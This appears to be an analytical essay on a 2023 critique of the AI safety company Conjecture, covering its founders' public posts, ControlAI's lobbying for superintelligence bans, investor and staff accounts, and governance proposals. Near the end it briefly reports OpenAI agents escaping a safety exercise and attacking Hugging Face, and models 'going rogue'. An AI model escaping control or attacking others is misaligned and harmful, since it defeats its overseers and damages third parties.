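Omega knew of several people in EA and AI safety who had tried to give Conjecture feedback privately and found it very hard. According to Omega, staff sometimes became defensive or missed the main point, and leaders produced many counter-arguments, none of which addressed that point. Some staff often implied that the critic had an ulterior motive.

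Conjecture described itself as unusually open. It had a standing offer to debate anyone, had organised public debates between researchers, and proposed that every AI organisation answer a questionnaire about its safety plans. It had sometimes declined private debates with people who did not want their views on record, and suspected that this had given it a reputation for avoiding criticism. It also considered the private Slack discussion of its plans in 2022 a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone.

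Omega said the declined debates were not the reason for its complaint. It welcomed public debates, including one between Christiano and Alfour, but it and many of the people who had given Conjecture feedback had no time to take part in one.

Both accounts could be true, because someone can enjoy arguing in public without being willing to take advice in private. Public debate also favours practised speakers like Leahy over a junior researcher with one awkward point to make. In its reply, Conjecture frankly admitted to weak research but was also suspicious of its critics' motives, which gives each account some support. Omega added an example to its revised version that readers could check, in which several people had publicly asked for details of Conjecture's cognitive emulation plan and the company had not answered them.

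### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

Four months after the critique, Conjecture's founders criticised the rest of the field in much harsher terms. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, published on 24 October 2023, Leahy and Alfour (2023) wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop, but publicly asked for less to seem reasonable. They called this lying, because it predictably led others to believe something false, and said people did it "for personal gain".

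Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to add safeguards or pause when its models reach set levels of danger. ARC had promoted the idea, and they accused Christiano by name of "the loudest silence". They said AI companies used the field's apparent moderation against them in meetings, and that people had often told them they were a minority voice. That last remark is relevant to Omega's charge about stature, since by October at least some of the people Conjecture was trying to persuade had heard that it did not speak for the field.

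LessWrong readers gave the post a score of 30, while replies from Christiano and from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt each scored more than 130. Christiano denied ever hiding his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but thought this would be costly and would need clearer evidence of danger. Greenblatt, who disclosed friendships with many of the people under attack, doubted that they held the belief Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. According to Greenblatt, many of them thought that policies other than a pause could bring the risk of an existential catastrophe below 10%. Greenblatt thought that well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring it below 5%. Greenblatt also argued that "stop" could mean different policies, so people were not refusing to make one simple demand. For example, a pause in training larger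 models would do much less than a halt to making AI chips.

Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano at ARC, objected that an accusation of bad faith needs strong evidence because it makes further discussion almost impossible, and that the post did not supply such evidence. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, said he would press a button to stop progress for 50 years, but he did not think it would be good policy for governments to impose a general pause. He compared the issue to climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying publicly that the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse environmentalism or an end to economic growth as the solution had substantially hurt the cause.

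On the EA Forum, where the post appeared under the names Leahy and Gabe, a commenter called Daniel argued by analogy that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. Another commenter complained that readers were picking at the post's style to avoid its substance. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour answered people who said that omissions are not lies.

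Not everyone who worked in policy took offence. One participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that people who hid their full beliefs made it harder for everyone else to be honest. This person had once held a very similar view, but had grown more sympathetic to those working with government after moving to Washington, and thought the words "lying" and "cowardice" were wrong.

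Blunt demands can also be defended as a tactic, because they make moderate ones look reasonable. ARC had called scaling policies a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, which annoyed Leahy and Alfour. But a proposal can be the middle ground only if somebody is asking for more. Even Hubinger had written that campaigning for pauses helped to build public support for regulation. Moderate proposals can also make blunt ones look extreme. Leahy and Alfour said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used scaling policies to portray a moratorium as the most extreme form of an extreme position.

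*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* is public evidence for Omega's earlier complaint that Conjecture's staff often attributed ulterior motives to their critics. In it, two of the company's founders attributed such motives to a whole field, with little evidence about the one person they singled out. They were also saying openly what they believed, as they asked others to do.

### ControlAI in Britain and the United States

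The same month, a group called ControlAI campaigned against responsible scaling in London. It hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover, with the slogan "No checks, No limits, No control" on the back. Neyman took this as an attack on Christiano. Another commenter thought the video quoted him fairly but might suggest that he supported the campaign. ControlAI's website at first named nobody. After 18 October, ControlAI updated it to say that its director, Andrea Miotti, also worked at Conjecture.

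ControlAI has since become a much more conventional lobbying group, with Leahy as its US director. ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff, and has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. The first figure includes both politicians and their aides, so the number of politicians ControlAI briefed in person is unclear. Neither figure measures how recipients responded.

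Independent reporting gives some support to the view that ControlAI has access to policymakers. On 23 July 2026, the congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system, and would require developers to keep the technical means of doing so. BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) lists ControlAI among the bill's public supporters, along with Americans for Responsible Innovation and others.

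A kill switch is a much weaker measure than a ban. In 2023 Leahy and Alfour condemned people who campaigned for the feasible option, and ControlAI now does support such an option, the kill switch. ControlAI states its larger aim openly, so it is not doing what they condemned, but by supporting a kill switch it concedes Daniel's point about the minimum wage.

Leahy and Alfour's demands have also become narrower. In 2023 they wanted all progress towards general AI to stop. Their 2026 paper, *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, calls for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence and international monitoring of the technologies that lead to it. They oppose a US ban on new data centres, which they describe as unilateral disarmament, because companies could move abroad or improve their algorithms instead, and China would have no reason to stop. They prefer agreements that take effect only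 once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first. The paper still opens with a warning about human extinction, but much of its argument is about American national security, whereas the 2023 post appealed to the conscience of AI safety researchers. Someone who shared Omega's suspicions might say that Leahy was telling an audience what it wanted to hear.

In Britain, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* links to a Guardian report from December 2025 on scores of parliamentarians who had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that by September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to back a ban proposed by Alex Sobel. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives the same number. The government replied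 that a ban was not the right approach. A month later, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

The idea of banning superintelligence had also reached the US Senate. On 23 September, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department for AI. The bill has not become law. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

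In June 2023, Conjecture told its critics to seek a ban on superintelligence, an idea few politicians had heard of at the time. Legislators in two countries now propose one, which counts against Omega's fear that alarming language would discredit the subject. Others had made similar forecasts. One commenter recalled that just before the Future of Life Institute published its letter, a very senior figure in AI policy called it stupid and said it would make later efforts much harder.

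Leahy cannot claim all the credit, however. Sanders's announcement cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by more than a thousand OpenAI agents that had escaped from a safety exercise. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, also linked the bills to growing fear of systems escaping human control. Events like these would have made policymakers more willing to listen to almost any group that had been warning about AI. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, explained ControlAI's progress differently, arguing that most policymakers had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, so telling them mattered more than looking respectable. If so, many of the people ControlAI briefed had no earlier opinion of Leahy to overcome.

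Access also does not rule out that Conjecture lost goodwill in 2023. A count of meetings leaves out everyone who declined one, and briefings of American legislators since 2025 are not evidence of what British officials thought two years earlier. Omega also predicted harm to other groups, which ControlAI's own meetings would not show. The officials whom Conjecture approached before June 2023, and the advisers who came after, could settle the question.

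## Accounts from investors' contacts and staff, and the advice drawn from them

Omega's first-ranked charge, misrepresentation, concerned Conjecture's dealings with investors and funders as well as with government. Omega said Conjecture presented itself to investors as a product company and to EA funders as a safety organisation. People who knew Conjecture's staff disputed this in the comments, so readers can compare testimony from both sides, which they cannot do for the claims about officials.

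### What Conjecture told investors

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* gives one specific example, from an experienced technical AI safety researcher. The researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in making products, although its main focus was safety. If the researcher remembered correctly, this is better evidence than a rumour because it came from Leahy himself. But it concerns what Leahy intended to tell investors, and Omega did not say that the researcher had heard him tell them this.

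In the comments, Omega added that multiple sources had described Conjecture's pitch to venture capitalists as "significantly more product-focused" than its pitch to EA. These sources had spoken either to the investors or to Conjecture leaders who took part in the negotiations, and Omega did not claim that any of them had sat in on a meeting. Secondhand accounts like these can still be very informative, but they include only the parts of the pitch that the negotiators chose to repeat. Two sources may also have heard about the same meeting, and Omega did not say how many investors the accounts covered.

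By contrast, current and former staff had given Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher with his own doubts about Conjecture's plans, the impression that Leahy was very direct about wanting to reduce existential risk. Hobbhahn had not spoken to the investors either, but as far as he knew, they all understood what they were investing in. He thought the backers he knew of, some of whom Omega had not named, cared more about safety than most venture capitalists do. He accepted that investors usually want profit and that some of the accounts contradicted each other, and he could not say who was right.

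Omega then narrowed its claim, saying that the pitch "gave the impression that Conjecture was primarily focused on developing products". It was not accusing Leahy of hiding his alignment plans from investors, which would have been hard to do while he was discussing them in public. It said Conjecture might have been more open with some investors than with others. Omega asked how close Hobbhahn's informants had been to the negotiations, and he replied that he could not share that.

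The narrower claim is easier to believe and much less damaging. A founder can truthfully show an investor a transcription tool and tell a donor about alignment research if the tool is supposed to pay for the research. The founder misrepresents the company if the investor and donor are left with incompatible ideas of how it will spend their money. Someone would have to compare the pitches to find out whether that happened. Publishing Conjecture's private discussion with regrantors, as the company offered to do, would have shown only the version presented to EA.

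In public answers to questions about the company, Conjecture's founders said they held a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and had been "very upfront" with investors about never wanting to give up control. If so, this favours Conjecture, because investors had fair warning that they could not force the founders to put profit first. But this is the founders' own account, and investors can accept such terms and still expect a product company.

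Omega cited Nat Friedman as a backer whose aims differed from Conjecture's. It said he had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly supported open source, which conflicted with Conjecture's infohazard policy. But Friedman could have disagreed with the founders and still known exactly what they intended.

Omega conceded the point only in the comments. The revised post still accused Conjecture of misrepresenting itself to funders, and Omega's advice still relied on that accusation.

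### What it was like to work there

One commenter on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* had considered writing a critical post about Conjecture before Omega's appeared. They had heard at least half a dozen stories, none of them positive, from people who worked there or had considered it. They understood that Leahy had told the interpretability team to work on cognitive emulation instead, and that most of the team had left. Conjecture had also abruptly cancelled an interpretability workshop after some participants had flown to Britain.

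A current employee replied that they enjoyed the job and had grown in it, and that all six colleagues they asked felt the same. A former employee broadly agreed, describing impressive colleagues and occasionally intense work, and recommended the company, especially to anyone in Europe who wanted to work on alignment.

These accounts are compatible. Suppose a company hires 30 people, and the 20 who are happy stay while the ten who are unhappy leave. Someone who asks six current employees will hear only good reports, and someone who knows six of those who left will hear only bad ones. Both will accurately repeat what they heard, but neither will learn that two-thirds of the people hired were happy.

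The critical commenter was likely to hear more bad stories than good ones, because people with a grievance have more reason to talk about their employer. Some of the people telling these stories may never have worked at Conjecture. The employee chose which colleagues to ask, and those colleagues may not have wanted to complain to a coworker. Six is also a small sample. If five out of 20 colleagues had been unhappy, six picked at random would all have been happy about 13% of the time, compared with about 0.5% if ten had been unhappy. If the six were typical and spoke freely, it is therefore unlikely that most of the remaining staff were miserable. The employee's survey does not show how people who had already left felt.

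The departures are not in dispute. Omega also reported that many interpretability researchers had left after the change of direction, including Lee Sharkey, lead author of Conjecture's post on sparse autoencoders (tools for separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret). Two researchers who published jointly as janus had left in late 2022. They had written the Conjecture post that Omega thought was the most popular in the field. High turnover is a fair warning to an applicant who wants a stable team, but when a company drops their subject, researchers may leave even if they have no complaint about how it treated them.

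In *Intellectual Progress in 2025*, Beren Millidge (2026), another researcher who left, listed joining Conjecture among his achievements of the decade. He wrote that he had "helped start the SAE boom", meaning the surge of interest in sparse autoencoders. If he is right, Conjecture abandoned interpretability before one of its own lines of work became popular. That would count against the decision to change direction, though it also suggests that the company was a good place to learn.

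### Advice to job seekers

In the original version of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Omega wrote that it "would advise against working at Conjecture". It expected work there to have little impact because the company's research had been weak. It also thought Conjecture's leaders were too inexperienced and too busy to be good mentors, and that most machine-learning jobs at prominent AI laboratories would teach people more. Omega found it plausible that Conjecture would do more harm than good, so it did not consider the company a safer choice than most of its competitors.

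A commenter, Bruce, asked what someone should do if they had an offer from Conjecture but none from the organizations Omega preferred. Bruce doubted that those organizations could take many more people, and had heard that the field was short of mentors. Omega promised to revise its advice. By 16 June it had changed the post to recommend "most other AI safety organizations above Conjecture" and removed the remark about doing more harm than good.

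Omega recommended the same alternatives in both versions: non-profits such as Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and FAR; the alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind; and academics such as Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt. It did not generally recommend working to make AI more capable at those companies. For people who mainly wanted to learn, in the revised version, it suggested a research assistantship, a PhD or an engineering job on an applied team at a large technology company. Omega was "somewhat ambivalent" between Conjecture and independent research, which it thought suited few people.

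Omega could now imagine Conjecture being the best option for a small number of people who met three conditions:

- They were excited by cognitive emulation.
- They could work independently with little mentorship.
- They were confident that they could resist any internal pressure to make AI more capable.

An applicant would struggle to judge the last of these, because Conjecture's secrecy rules might hide what colleagues were working on.

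Omega expected that very few people with an offer from Conjecture would have no better option, because safety organisations competed for the same few candidates. It gave no figures and did not consider where people lived. DeepMind was in London, but most of the other places Omega named were in the United States. One commenter credited Conjecture with helping to make London a centre for AI safety that Europeans could reach more easily than the Bay Area. Someone who could not move might have been choosing between Conjecture and an ordinary engineering job. Hobbhahn had asked current and former Conjecture staff about that choice. They expected to learn more at Conjecture for a career in alignment than on a non-alignment team at Google, though they had all chosen to work there themselves.

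Omega preferred other employers partly because of its concerns about Leahy's character, but it also cited weak research and a shortage of mentors. Someone who rejected every accusation of dishonesty could still follow the advice for those other reasons.

### Whether a warning needs stronger evidence than a recommendation

Hobbhahn at first thought that telling alignment researchers not to join a company required "an extremely high bar of evidence". He could imagine an inexperienced reader deciding not to apply because of Omega's post, which he thought would be unjustified. He had privately given similar warnings to people whose circumstances he knew, but a public warning reaches many more people, most of whom know much less about the field.

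Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed. He had advised individuals against particular employers on less evidence than Omega had collected. He pointed out that nobody would object if someone publicly called Conjecture a great place to work and gave no reasons. Shah saw two arguments for being stricter with warnings than with praise: people start new projects too rarely, so encouragement is valuable, and praise motivates people in a way that criticism does not.

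He gave more weight to the opposing argument that every organisation has an incentive to recommend itself, while people who warn against it usually gain nothing and may suffer for it. An organisation will also point out mistakes in a warning but has no reason to correct excessive praise. Readers therefore hear too few warnings, and demanding more evidence for them would make this worse. Ideally, Shah would have asked for more evidence for recommendations.

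Hobbhahn changed his mind and agreed that warnings should not need more evidence than recommendations, writing on LessWrong that this was "an important update". He still thought that both should come with conditions where they would matter to the reader, and that Omega should have worded its advice differently. The revised version partly addressed that objection.

Shah's argument depends on the organisation being able to correct the mistakes. Conjecture could have corrected claims about its research or its voting shares, though it chose not to reply line by line. It could not easily correct an account of a conversation when neither the conversation nor the investor was identified. Shah's case for a lower standard is therefore stronger for Omega's public evidence than for its confidential sources.

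The two also disagreed about how to judge a young research group. Hobbhahn said Conjecture was trying many ideas in the hope that one would succeed, so its method mattered more than its early results. He considered it a good sign that the company had responded to disappointing work by testing ideas faster. Shah replied that supporters should then explain why they expected the method to succeed. Omega liked this kind of research in principle, but thought $10 million and a team of about 20 were a lot to support on speculation alone.

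### Funding and control of the company

In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Omega opposed further funding for Conjecture until the company addressed Omega's main concerns. Omega wanted EA funders to insist on a corporate structure at least as strong as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and to wait for Conjecture to produce some high-quality research. It acknowledged that most large EA funders had already turned Conjecture down or given it much less than it requested.

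Omega feared that commercial pressure would draw Conjecture into the AI race. If Conjecture launched a successful product, a competitor could copy and improve it using a more powerful model. Conjecture would then have to train its own leading model or pay a rival for one. Its transcription tool, Verbalize, already had several competitors, although one commenter noted that it could distinguish between speakers, which OpenAI's free Whisper model could not do by itself.

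This fear is in some tension with the advice to funders. Omega believed that Conjecture had turned back to venture capital because EA funders would not fund its plans, so a further refusal would make it more dependent on investors who wanted profit. To address this, Omega proposed conditions on any new funding. It asked Conjecture to show both investors and safety researchers its plan for balancing profit and safety. It also advised the company to stop hiring junior staff until it had a promising line of research, and perhaps to shrink. One LessWrong commenter instead recommended more staff and more money, because cognitive emulation was so ambitious.

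According to Omega, venture capitalists owned about a third of Conjecture, but the founders held most of the votes, so no one could outvote them. Investors could still refuse to put in more money. Omega suggested "springing governance", in which an independent board takes over the voting power once the company meets a preset condition.

Suppose a company's founders control it and own 60% of its shares. Its charter passes their votes to five outsiders who own no shares if the company's value reaches $500 million. After it reaches that value, a customer offers a huge contract for a more powerful model. The founders would still receive 60% of any profit paid to shareholders, but the outsiders could reject the contract as too dangerous without losing money themselves.

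Such a rule leaves the founders free to run a small company and restrains them when more is at stake. But Omega expected Conjecture to choose the board, and founders might choose their friends. A company might also train a dangerous model before its valuation reached the threshold. Omega suggested signs of imminent artificial general intelligence as another trigger, but people would argue about whether those signs had appeared. At Conjecture, the board would also have needed access to secret projects, and the founders would have had to abandon their stated aim of never giving up control.

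One commenter found it absurd to use OpenAI as a standard, because it might prove the most destructive organisation yet. The commenter also thought that Conjecture's infohazard policy, even without legal force, put the company well ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Omega replied that it was comparing legal structures. At the time, OpenAI capped its investors' profits and was controlled by a non-profit, and Conjecture had neither arrangement. Omega's distinction is sound, but the commenter had a good answer to it, which was that structure perhaps did not matter much if OpenAI had an excellent one and still behaved badly.

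OpenAI's later history gives that answer some support. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days, after most staff threatened to leave. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the profit cap and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Its board includes Paul Christiano, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Omega had used Christiano as an example of someone with the research experience that Conjecture's leaders lacked.

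### Career fairs, events and training programmes

Omega also asked other groups to consider how far they wanted to "legitimize" Conjecture. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* gave several examples of what Omega saw as implicit endorsement. Conjecture had stalls at EA career fairs, and the Lightcone Offices, a workspace for the safety community in the Bay Area, had hosted Conjecture's staff and events. Individuals recommended the company to job seekers, mostly without knowing about Omega's concerns.

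Omega gave its most specific advice about MATS and ARENA, the training programmes that Conjecture hosted. It expected both to do more good than harm and was grateful for Conjecture's support. But it thought participants might become more inclined to work at Conjecture or hesitate to criticise it. Omega suggested that the programmes find a more neutral British host, or hire staff through a firm that acts as their legal employer. Failing that, it wanted a clear legal separation from Conjecture and a policy on conflicts of interest.

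This is some of Omega's best advice because it does not depend on the disputed stories. A company that both hosts a training programme and recruits from the same field has a conflict of interest even if everyone who runs it is honest. Omega added that it did not want people to shun Conjecture and that they should still read the company's research if they found it useful.

### Conjecture after the critique

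Omega set three conditions for improving its view of Leahy. He could have met two of them publicly, by publishing a plan for balancing profit and safety and by acknowledging his part in forming Stability AI. The third was that he and Conjecture present themselves better to outsiders, and Omega would have had to judge that from what others told it, perhaps the same confidential sources.

Leahy ran Conjecture for almost three more years and published a roadmap for 2025 and beyond. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised. The article does not make clear whether the company was dissolved, and it does not give staff or funding figures for the end or mention what happened to Verbalize or Conjecture's other products.

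Omega thought Conjecture would probably have trouble with its products and turn to building larger language models. Leahy left the company and went on to campaign against superintelligence. His departure does not show whether the products failed, or whether investors had expected the company to put products first.
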